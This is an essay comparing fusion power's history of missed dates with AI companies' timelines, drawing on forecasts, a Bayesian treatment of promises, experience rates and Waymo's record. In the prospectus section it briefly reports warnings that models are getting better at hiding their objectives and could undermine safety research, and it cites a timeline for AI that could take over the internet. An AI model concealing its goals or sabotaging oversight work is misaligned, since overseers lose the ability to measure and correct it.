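Jassby proposes that the fewer results a fusion design has produced, the shorter the time its developers promise. He reports that by the end of 2019, General Fusion, Helion and Lockheed had produced no neutrons from fusion, and TAE had produced very few. Fusing deuterium releases neutrons, so their number shows how much fusion took place. Yet all four companies had promised commercial power by 2024 at the latest. The tokamak has by far the best results of any magnetic design, but its supporters in government programs expect to need decades.

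He gives two reasons besides the investors' horizon. Developers assume the plasma will behave as simple theory predicts, and they don't yet know about practical problems such as shielding and keeping a good vacuum. Spitzer's early machines fit this explanation well, and so does NIF, though its designers had far more data than any startup.

The rule partly describes how any engineering project goes, since people find more problems as they do more work. Commonwealth is also an exception to it. The company is building a tokamak, the design with the most results behind it, and still promises a plant in the early 2030s. Jassby goes further and concludes that a fusion power reactor "will never be implemented". His examples don't support this, because they show only that the dates were wrong, and a design can work long after its developers said it would.

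### Holdren's critique and the companies' reply

John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, expects fusion much later than the companies do. In a critique for the Belfer Center, updated in January 2026, he says he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He thinks investors have put a lot of venture capital into schemes with "no chance of success". He also worries that the hype could delay fusion if companies rush to build plants around designs that turn out to be dead ends, or if disappointed investors leave.

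Holdren uses the 2023 record run at JET, a large tokamak near Oxford, to show how far fusion has to go. The run produced an average of 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds, a third of the heating power put into the plasma. A power plant could have turned this into about 7 megawatts of electricity. The machine was drawing about 500 megawatts, roughly seventy times as much.

The companies reply that two conditions have changed. Private investors now pay for work that governments would not fund, and new superconductors make stronger magnets. Older superconducting magnets reached about 13 tesla, while new ones reach 20. In a tokamak of a given size, fusion power grows roughly with the fourth power of the field, so the new magnets could raise it by a factor of (20/13)⁴, or about 5.6. Engineers can instead build a much smaller machine with the same power. Alex Creely, who oversees tokamak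 operations at Commonwealth, describes this as combining "relatively well-known physics" with a new material.

The argument about magnets is good, and it weakens Holdren's comparison. JET had copper coils, and Jassby notes that the magnets draw most of the electricity such machines use. Superconducting magnets would save most of the magnets' share, so the factor of seventy overstates how far a machine like SPARC would have to go. Holdren also says he has not followed fusion closely since January 2017, before Commonwealth existed.

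But better magnets do not solve the problems that he thinks are almost as hard as breakeven. A plant would still need durable walls and its own supply of tritium, and in a smaller machine with the same output, more neutrons would hit each square meter of wall. Helion's fuel, a mix of deuterium and helium-3, would produce fewer neutrons, but Holdren says most fusion scientists expect such fuels to work much later than deuterium and tritium, if at all.

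Private money is a more doubtful improvement. At least for the companies that attract it, it has met the funding condition that the 1976 program never met, but it comes with a shorter time horizon and less scrutiny. Steve Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told Abrams that there is "an awful lot of hype behind closed doors with venture capitalists", because scientists around the world cannot examine the claims as they do in public programs.

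Helion's new date still depends on government help. Kirtley told Heatmap News that he wants Congress to extend a tax credit for clean manufacturing, which begins to phase out in 2030, the year Orion is supposed to reach full power. If Congress lets the credit lapse and Orion is late, Helion could attribute the delay to a lack of government support, as the planners of 1976 could.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's dates

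| Statement | Milestone | Due | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Partly met, with a few months left |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "intern-level" AI research assistant | September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's definition |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | Not yet due |

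Both companies gave their dates around the time they were raising money. Anthropic announced $3.5 billion of new investment in the same week as its recommendations to the White House. OpenAI gave its dates alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing, on the day it finished a restructuring that made raising capital easier. The timing is suspicious, but these companies raise money so often that they would find it hard to announce anything at another time.

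#### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is demanding. The AI must be able to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, use all the tools a person would use for digital work, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

In mathematics, AI arguably reached this level in November with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is further behind in the other disciplines and has not yet shown that it can run a laboratory as well as a leading scientist. Unless that changes within a few months, Anthropic will miss its date under the full definition. Even the AI Futures Project gave a similar milestone only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

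Missing by a year would still be good by fusion's standards. If powerful AI arrives at the start of 2028, it will have taken about 34 months from Anthropic's statement instead of the expected 22. That is a delay ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.4 for building NIF.

#### The research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the earlier of its two goals, an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of them amounting to a few days' work for an experienced person. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reported that Altman repeated the claim later that month and told CNBC that he had no timeline for selling shares to the public.

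According to the evidence OpenAI published, AI agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Between January and July, their success rate rose at most levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the tasks in the definition take a few days. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

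It seems fair to count the date as met, because the definition allows for human direction and sets no minimum success rate. A human intern who needed help with half of their day-long assignments would still be an intern, though perhaps nobody would leave them to work alone for a week. But the loose definition also made the milestone rather easy to pass, and OpenAI chose the measurements, as Fortune (2026) noted.

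The goal for March 2028 is much harder, because that system would set its own research questions. In August, high-level planning was still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The date is also conditional, because OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough. It also says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement. OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward the goal but gives no probability of meeting either the safety condition or the goal itself.

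### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, a legal document that tells investors about the company's business and what could go wrong with it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section has almost 70,000 words, while Meta's had under 16,000.

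Some of the warnings are unusual for a company selling shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern. It also warns that models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

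Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and in September he gave a timeline of six to twelve months for AI that could take over the internet. By contrast, the warnings that Ortutay and Nolan quote from the prospectus describe what "could" or "may" happen, without probabilities or dates.

The law explains much of this difference. Investors can sue a company if its prospectus contains false statements or leaves out serious risks. US law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits if they come with proper warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to include every danger they could think of and to leave out any date the company might miss.

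Anthropic's prospectus is decent evidence that its managers do not regard rapid progress and its dangers as a mere slogan, but it is not evidence for any particular year. A commentary in The State of AI argues that warning about extinction used to be easy for Anthropic, because it supported the company's image as the careful developer, and that the same warning means more in a prospectus, for which the company is liable. This is only half right, because the company would face legal trouble for hiding a risk, but little or none for mentioning one that never materializes.

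A prospectus also has to attract buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its prospectus, mentions extinction only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. In his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He puts its commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion. Such an expensive bet on fast progress is harder to dismiss than a date in a speech, although the company is making it largely with investors' money.

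### Are AI dates sales talk?

If AI companies give early dates in order to sell, people with nothing to sell should give later ones. In 2025 they did:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | What an early date could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Investment and government support |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | AI as good as top experts at nearly everything | 2028 | Attention |
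| Lifland, April 2025 | The same | 2031 | Attention |
| Metaculus, most of 2025 | AGI | 2032 or 2033 | Nothing, unless it is right |

Academic researchers' middle date in the 2023 survey was later still, at 2047. The forecasts are for different milestones, so the gaps between them are approximate, but the company with the most to gain gave the earliest date.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that these people differ in more than their interests. Company staff see unreleased models, and people who believe that AI will arrive soon are more likely to work on it. Either could lead to earlier dates without any salesmanship. Similarly, someone who expected a working fusion reactor in 2060 would probably not found a fusion startup.

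Kokotajlo's case helps separate these explanations because his financial interests changed and his forecasts are on record. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, his median for AGI was 2029. While he worked there and held equity, it was 2027. In 2024 he left and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI, though he believed this would cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let departing staff keep their equity.) A year after he left, his median was 2028. So he already expected AGI soon when he had no money at stake, and he still did after he had been willing to give the money up.

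Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He then expected AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 50. Christiano, whose warning is even more urgent, wants a pause. None of them was trying to sell AI with an early date. But alarming forecasts do bring them attention, and most of them know each other's arguments, so their forecasts are not independent.

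Events since the companies gave their dates are better evidence. Independent AI forecasters have moved their dates closer to the companies'. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, earlier than OpenAI's date for its own, less demanding researcher. Part of the evidence for that change came from Anthropic itself, through METR's report. Academics had expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2050. Fusion companies, by contrast, have moved their dates closer to their critics', as Helion did when it gave up on reaching full operation before 2030.

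Anthropic's date was probably too early, by a year or two if the fastest forecasters are right. The academics had less to gain, but their dates appear to have been too late by much more. These errors give little support to the simple claim that AI dates are sales talk.

### What an interest shows about a date

A company's need for money makes its date weaker evidence, but doesn't make the date wrong. How much weaker depends on how often companies that will fail make the same promise as companies that will succeed. Suppose a reader thinks that a fusion company has a 20% chance of finishing a plant by 2028, and then hears the company promise exactly that. The percentages here are invented:

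| Kind of company | Promises 2028 if it will succeed | Promises 2028 if it will fail | Chance of success after the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not need money | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Needs money | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Follows Jassby's rule | 50% | 80% | 14% |

In the middle row, for example, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 27%. A promise from a company that needs money is very weak evidence, so the estimate should stay close to 20%. The promise is a reason to expect the plant later only if companies that will fail are more likely to promise an early date than companies that will succeed, as in the last row. Many sceptics read promises this way. Under Jassby's rule, fusion startups belong in the last row, and their record so far gives this some support.

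Anthropic and OpenAI do not fit that row, because they have some of the best results in their field and also give some of the earliest dates, the opposite of Jassby's rule. Their dates belong nearer the middle row, so a reader should mostly set them aside and look at evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company. Helion publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether Polaris works as it should. Anthropic had at least as strong a financial interest in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came out the day after its shares began trading, but anyone with a computer and the Lean files can check that proof.

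## What separates fields that arrive from fields that keep receding

Readers who don't want to rely on a company's word can also look at how other technologies developed. Supporters of fusion often compare it to computer chips. For decades, fusion's triple product (a plasma's temperature times its density times how long it stays confined) grew about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles roughly every two years.

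Brian Potter, who wrote the Institute for Progress history of fusion, thinks the comparison between fusion and chips is misleading. Chips already worked when they began doubling, but a machine that barely works will still barely work when it is twice as good. For example, early jet engines broke down after a few seconds, and an engine that ran for twice as long was still useless.

Potter compares fusion with the early years of other inventions instead. Thomas Edison's carbon-thread light bulb lasted 14.5 hours in 1879, and by 1880 some of his bulbs lasted almost 1,400. Guglielmo Marconi could send a radio signal about 30 feet in 1894 and 2,100 miles in 1901. The first nuclear fission reactor produced half a watt in 1942, and the first submarine reactors produced 10 million watts in 1954. Turning these figures into doubling times puts them on the same scale as fusion and AI:

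| Technology | What improved | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | Hours before burning out | 1879 to 1880 | About 2 months |
| Radio | Distance of transmission | 1894 to 1901 | 4.5 months |
| Fission reactor | Power | 1942 to 1954 | 6 months |
| AI | Length of software task completed half the time | 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Fusion | Triple product | Until about 2000 | Roughly 2 years |

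On this scale AI is close to fission and far from fusion. But the figures slightly overstate the progress of the successful inventions. Enrico Fermi's team deliberately kept the first reactor at half a watt because it had no cooling or shielding, so part of the later increase in power was easy.

Fusion's prospects also looked much better at some times than at others. In 1990 the American planners reported that gain had improved more than ten-thousandfold since 1976, doubling about once a year. Someone applying Potter's test then might have been fairly hopeful. But progress in the triple product had tapered off by the early 2000s, because nobody had built the next, larger machine.

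Potter accepts one excuse for fusion, which is that Edison and Marconi drew on decades of research into electricity, while fusion researchers had to work out how hot plasma behaves as they built machines to hold it. He also points out that investors normally abandon a technology that improves this slowly. Spitzer had assumed that the work would stop if plasma proved hard to confine. Fusion is a famous example of a receding date partly because governments kept funding it, while most of the other fields whose dates might have kept receding were shut down early.

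### The atomic bomb, solar power and driverless cars

In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr made a conditional forecast when he said that nobody could build an atomic bomb without turning the United States into "one huge factory". The government then met the condition by spending about $2 billion and employing more than 100,000 people, and it had a bomb by 1945. Bohr later told a colleague that the country had done just what he described.

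Defenders of fusion like this example because it shows what enough money can do, but physicists already understood the chain reaction fairly well when the spending began. They mostly lacked enriched uranium and plutonium, which factories could make. In 1951 fusion researchers lacked an understanding of plasma, and it is much less clear how fast money could have produced one.

Solar power arrived earlier than official forecasters expected. Its cost fell by 90% in 15 years, and the International Energy Agency's forecasts were certainly too cautious for years. According to the blog Live in the Future, the drop upended every long-range forecast the agency published during those 15 years, though "every" may be too strong.

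Driverless cars went into service later than predicted. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to ride in one within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That took eight years instead of five, a delay ratio of 1.6, which is lower than the ratio for building NIF.

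Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company opened it to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Its cars have driven more than 300 million miles on their own (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). In California alone they completed about 1.5 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

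### Useful products before the final goal

A technology that is useful before it is finished can earn money along the way, and its customers show developers what doesn't work. Radio was useful to ships before it could reach across an ocean, and solar cells powered satellites when they were still too expensive for houses.

Fusion has had very little to sell. One possible early product was a hybrid, in which a fusion machine would make fuel for ordinary nuclear power stations, using a less demanding plasma than a pure fusion plant needs. Conn (1999) recalls in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, fusion's supporters no longer wanted a connection with nuclear power and stopped studying the hybrid. Laser fusion did have an early use in weapons research, which helped NIF survive its missed deadline.

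AI already has many useful products, which people use for work and study whether or not AGI ever comes. Google's Gemini app has a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

The atomic bomb is a counterexample. It had no use until it worked, yet few commercial products could be developed as quickly. A government at war was willing to pay for the whole project in advance.

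### Support that grows with results

If better results bring in more money, each success pays for the next attempt. Robert Conn, a fusion engineer who had worked in the field since about 1970, concluded that this had not happened in American fusion. He argued that scientific achievements had never been enough to produce a major, lasting rise in funding, and that outside events had caused every large change. His main examples, in the money of the time, are:

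| Outside event | Program | Yearly budget before | Yearly budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, 1973 | Magnetic fusion | $30 million in 1970 | Over $300 million by 1980 |
| US–Soviet summit in Geneva, 1985 | Magnetic fusion | About $450 million in 1984 | About $360 million by 1990 |
| Halt to nuclear weapons tests, 1992 | Laser fusion | About $200 million | Over $500 million in 1999 |
| Republican victory in Congress, 1994 | Magnetic fusion | About $360 million | About $240 million in 1997 |

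The weapons example is the most convincing. Scientists had been asking for a laser like NIF since the mid-1980s, and the Department of Energy had kept refusing. Many weapons designers opposed it because they wanted the money for underground tests. When the tests stopped, they began to support it, although the scientific case had not suddenly improved.

The Geneva summit is a weaker example. Conn credits it with protecting fusion through the late 1980s, but by his own figures the budget fell by a fifth. It is also easy to find an outside event near any budget change. And Conn had a stake in concluding that a fusion program should stay broad and ready for the next opportunity, because he chaired the committee that reorganized the program along those lines in 1996.

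Experimental results affected how officials divided the money. Officials ended theta pinch research after discouraging experiments, and gave up on magnetic mirrors partly because the existing ones performed below expectations. But good results did not protect the total fusion budget. Congress cut it by a third in 1996, two years after Princeton's TFTR set its power record.

To predict fusion funding, a forecaster in 1972 would have had to foresee an oil embargo, a summit, the end of the Cold War and an election. Because funding depends on such events, even a forecaster who knows plasma physics well will find it hard to turn a conditional date into an unconditional one.

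Private investors respond to results somewhat more. Commonwealth raised $1.8 billion in 2021 after it tested one of its new magnets, and Potter thinks this encouraged other investors to look for similar companies. Fusion companies raised another $4.5 billion in the year to the summer of 2026. Outside events still help fusion companies. *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026), a Financial Times item reposted by nuclear-news, mentions energy shocks, geopolitical instability, climate change and AI's demand for electricity.

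In AI, revenue has grown along with ability. Xinhua reports that Google's cloud business, which sells computing and AI services, took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Some of its customers are AI companies spending investors' money, so these figures are not purely a measure of how useful AI is. But a business this profitable can fund much of its own next attempt, which no fusion program has been able to do.

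Driverless cars arrived without such an income. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), though the division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. A patient and very rich owner can evidently fund a technology in place of customers for more than a decade.

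### Short and cheap trials

Researchers who can test an idea in a day can be wrong hundreds of times and still succeed, as Edison could by trying one filament after another. In fusion, Conn estimates that about ten years pass between an outside event and a large working machine. TFTR began serious operation in 1983, ten years after the oil embargo, and NIF took longer. At that pace, a physicist might see three or four such machines in a career.

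The expense also makes each trial less ambitious. At the end of 1974, officials told laboratory leaders that the next big tokamak could cost no more than $100 million. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a machine that would aim for ignition, but it would have cost far more. Princeton proposed a cheaper machine that would aim only for breakeven. It became TFTR, which eventually cost over $300 million, partly because of inflation.

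#### What fusion would cost after the first plant

Slow, expensive trials would remain a problem even after somebody built a working plant, because companies usually make a product cheaper by making it many times. Economists measure this with the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total number built doubles. If the first plant costs C₁ and the experience rate is x, the plant numbered n costs

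Cₙ = C₁ × (1 − x)^(log₂ n)

Tang, Noll and Schmidt (2026), at ETH Zurich, estimated the rate for fusion. No fusion plants exist to measure, so they looked at how size, complexity and the need for customization had affected the rate for other technologies. Fusion plants would be large, extremely complex and partly different from site to site, which suggested a rate of 2–8%. Earlier cost projections had assumed 8–20%.

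Comparison rates from Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion’s future economics* show how much this matters:

| Technology | Experience rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.7 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 |
| Fusion, highest estimate | 8% | 8.3 |
| Fusion, lowest estimate | 2% | 34 |
| Fission | 2% | 34 |

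Starting from one plant, 8.3 doublings means about 320 plants, and 34 doublings would mean 17 billion. Halving the cost of fusion at a 2% learning rate would take 34 doublings, so in practice experience alone would never do it.

*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), which collects cost data from 56 sources, shows how far published estimates depend on faster learning. The average estimate was about $12,600 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2018 dollars, for a first magnetic fusion plant and about $6,100 for the tenth, which implies an experience rate of nearly 20%. At 8%, the tenth plant would cost about $9,500 per kilowatt, and at 2%, about $11,800.

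Electricity would cost about $207 per megawatt-hour from the first plant and $115 from the tenth, according to the published figures. Böhnlein and colleagues consider even the lower price uncompetitive because it is in the same range as electricity from today's fission reactors, which they say already can't compete with renewables and batteries. They assumed investors would want a 7% return. A return of 3% or 5% would lower the cost by 19–38%, so their conclusion depends partly on financing terms.

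Fusion companies reject the low experience rates. Bob Mumgaard, Commonwealth's chief executive, objects that the ETH researchers have no connection with fusion and never spoke to industry leaders, according to C3 News Mag's *Zap Energy*. His objection doesn't address the argument about size and complexity. A small reactor that a factory could mass-produce would address it better, and several startups hope to build one. Tang and colleagues also want researchers to look for designs whose costs could fall further.

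This has little effect on the date of a demonstration plant, since a first plant can run at a loss, but it matters for commercial power. Fusion could reach the grid in the 2030s and still lack customers decades later.

AI developers have much shorter trials. They can test many ideas on small models within days, and even their largest training runs take months rather than a decade. They can also copy a trained model at almost no cost, so they don't need to build hundreds of units before the next one becomes affordable.

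Frequent trials are not enough. NIF's researchers had years of shots to learn from, and ignition still came ten years late. When a shot failed, they often couldn't tell why.

### Several independent routes

A field with several routes to its goal can keep going when one of them fails. Engineers on the atomic bomb project, for example, enriched uranium by more than one method and also made plutonium. When they found in 1944 that their simple gun design would not work with plutonium, they kept it for uranium and turned to a more difficult design they had already begun to study for the plutonium bomb.

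American fusion began with several routes too. In the 1950s researchers tried pinches, which squeeze the plasma with its own electric current, as well as magnetic mirrors and Spitzer's stellarator. By the early 1990s budget cuts had left the magnetic program almost entirely dependent on the tokamak. Conn thinks this made the program an easy target for later cuts, because critics could say it had chosen too early. Startups have since revived many routes, and an industry report counted ten main approaches in 2023.

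The 1950s also provide the counterexample of fusion, where having several kinds of machine was little protection. When the US, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their fusion research in 1958, it turned out that none of them had confined a plasma well enough. The machines looked different, but they all failed because the plasma was unstable.

AI may have the same weakness. Many companies are competing, but nearly all train large neural networks on similar chips and data. If that method has a limit, most will probably reach it at about the same time. They have found new ways to improve before, such as the reasoning models of 2024, but those added to the method rather than replacing it. Of the first four features, AI does worst on this one.

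### A measure that tracks the goal

With trustworthy measurements, researchers can tell which approaches to drop and which to copy. In 1957 British scientists announced that they had achieved fusion in a pinch machine called ZETA. They retracted the claim a few months later because a few stray fast particles had made the plasma look hotter than it was. When Soviet scientists reported excellent results from tokamaks in 1968, others suspected the same mistake. A British team then took a new laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures. By 1972, countries outside the Soviet Union were building 17 tokamaks.

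Since then fusion has had some of the best measures of any unfinished technology, yet it still hasn't arrived. Gain and the triple product measure the plasma, and a power plant needs much more than a good plasma. In July 2026, economists and physicists proposed a broader measure called "economic Q". It combines ten quantities, including the energy a plant produces and consumes and the cost of building it, according to Physics World's *Researchers propose economic Q metric for judging fusion power plant viability*. Andrew Lo of MIT, who helped invent the measure, says the field won't get the money it needs unless it translates its science into economics.

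AI has dozens of test scores, and perhaps the most useful is the length of the software tasks it can complete. But software is only part of the cognitive work that AGI would have to cover, and researchers choose test tasks that are easy to grade. So AI meets this criterion for coding, but whether it does for AGI is doubtful.

### A known distance to the goal

Physicists have known since 1957 roughly what a plasma must do for fusion to sustain itself, because the engineer John Lawson calculated it. If progress is steady, a known distance gives a date:

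time left = doubling time × log₂(improvement still needed)

By 2000 the best gain in a tokamak was about 0.6, and ITER is meant to reach 10. That is an improvement by a factor of about 17, or four doublings, which would have taken a little over four years at the pace of 1976 to 1990. The improvement needed was known and quite small, but nobody built a machine that could achieve it, and ITER is not due to start running on deuterium and tritium until 2039.

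AI is in the opposite position. Progress has been fast and fairly steady, but nobody knows how much more AGI needs. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, AGI would take 23 months if it requires tasks 10 times as long as today's, and 93 months, or not quite eight years, if it requires tasks 10,000 times as long. A thousandfold error in the required task length would thus move the date by less than six years. With a doubling time of two years, the same error would move it by about 20 years.

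This gives AI forecasters an advantage that critics who stress the unknown distance to AGI tend to overlook. It depends on two assumptions, that the pace holds and that longer software tasks eventually add up to AGI. If the second assumption is false, continued doubling will not lead to AGI.

Marconi's transatlantic signal shows that inventors can reach a goal without knowing how close they are to it. Many physicists expected radio waves to travel straight out into space instead of following the curve of the Earth. Marconi tried anyway, and a layer of the upper atmosphere that nobody had yet identified reflected the waves back down.

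### The case for AI and the case against

On most comparisons, AI looks like a field that arrives. It has useful products, growing income and quick trials, and by Potter's measure it is improving about as fast as fission reactors did. Its results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean community certified in November 2026, 24 years before researchers had expected AI to solve such a problem.

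The sceptics' better arguments are about the gap between scoring well on tests and doing a job. OpenAI's agents often needed a person to step in on tasks lasting most of a working day, and METR found only a small speedup in its study of programmers, though it believes the true figure is higher. Real work comes with unclear instructions, missing information and colleagues who change their minds, and tests mostly leave these out.

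AGI also requires AI to succeed at every kind of work in its definition, which covers nearly everything, so the slowest kind determines its date. Fusion needs only one of its forty or fifty companies to succeed. If there are ten kinds of work, and AI has an independent 90% chance of being able to do each by 2030, the chance that it can do all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance would be higher if one advance helps with several kinds of work at once, as has often happened.

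A few slow tasks can also limit how fast a whole project goes. If AI did 95% of a research project instantly and people did the other 5% at their old speed, the project would go at most 20 times as fast. If AI did 80%, it would go 5 times as fast.

Driverless cars provide the best evidence both of a field arriving and of one that keeps receding. Six years after the first public rides, Waymo's remote staff still had to help its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider. But collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate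 in the seven quarters on record.

Waymo sells hundreds of thousands of rides a week without having solved the last few percent of driving. AI could similarly change much of work while people still argue about whether it counts as AGI. Slow progress on the last tasks is a good reason to expect strictly defined AGI later than test scores suggest, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait for AI that matters to most people's jobs.

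### The danger of choosing cases in hindsight

These six features would make an unreliable scorecard. The comparison includes only six technologies that arrived and one that keeps receding, so a feature could separate the two groups by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each technology had a given feature, that feature would separate fusion from all six of the others one time in 64. With fifty such features, the chance of at least one perfect fit would be about 54%.

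Fields are also easier to score once we know how they turned out. Fusion would have scored well in 1955, because its machines were small and quick to build, researchers had several approaches to try, and budgets were rising fast. Large losses, missed dates and almost nothing to sell would have given driverless cars a low score in 2018.

Of the six, whether trials were short and cheap would have been the most useful to check at the time. Anyone reading ERDA's plan in 1976 could see that even the aggressive Logic III would finish a new machine only every six or seven years, so if one disappointed, researchers would need about that long to try again. Edison, Marconi and the makers of solar cells could correct a mistake within days or months, and Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet.

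The rule still fails for the atomic bomb, which required enormous factories and whose builders ran only one full test before using it. It also would not have predicted fusion's troubles in the 1950s. It is little help in predicting dates, because a field with quick trials can be late, as driverless cars were. But it does help estimate how much time each mistake will take up. A wrong idea in AI now usually sets its developers back days or months, so a forecast can still come true after many of them. Those setbacks could grow longer if training runs keep getting longer, or if further progress comes to depend on laboratory experiments, clinical trials or new factories, which take as long for an AI company as for anyone else.
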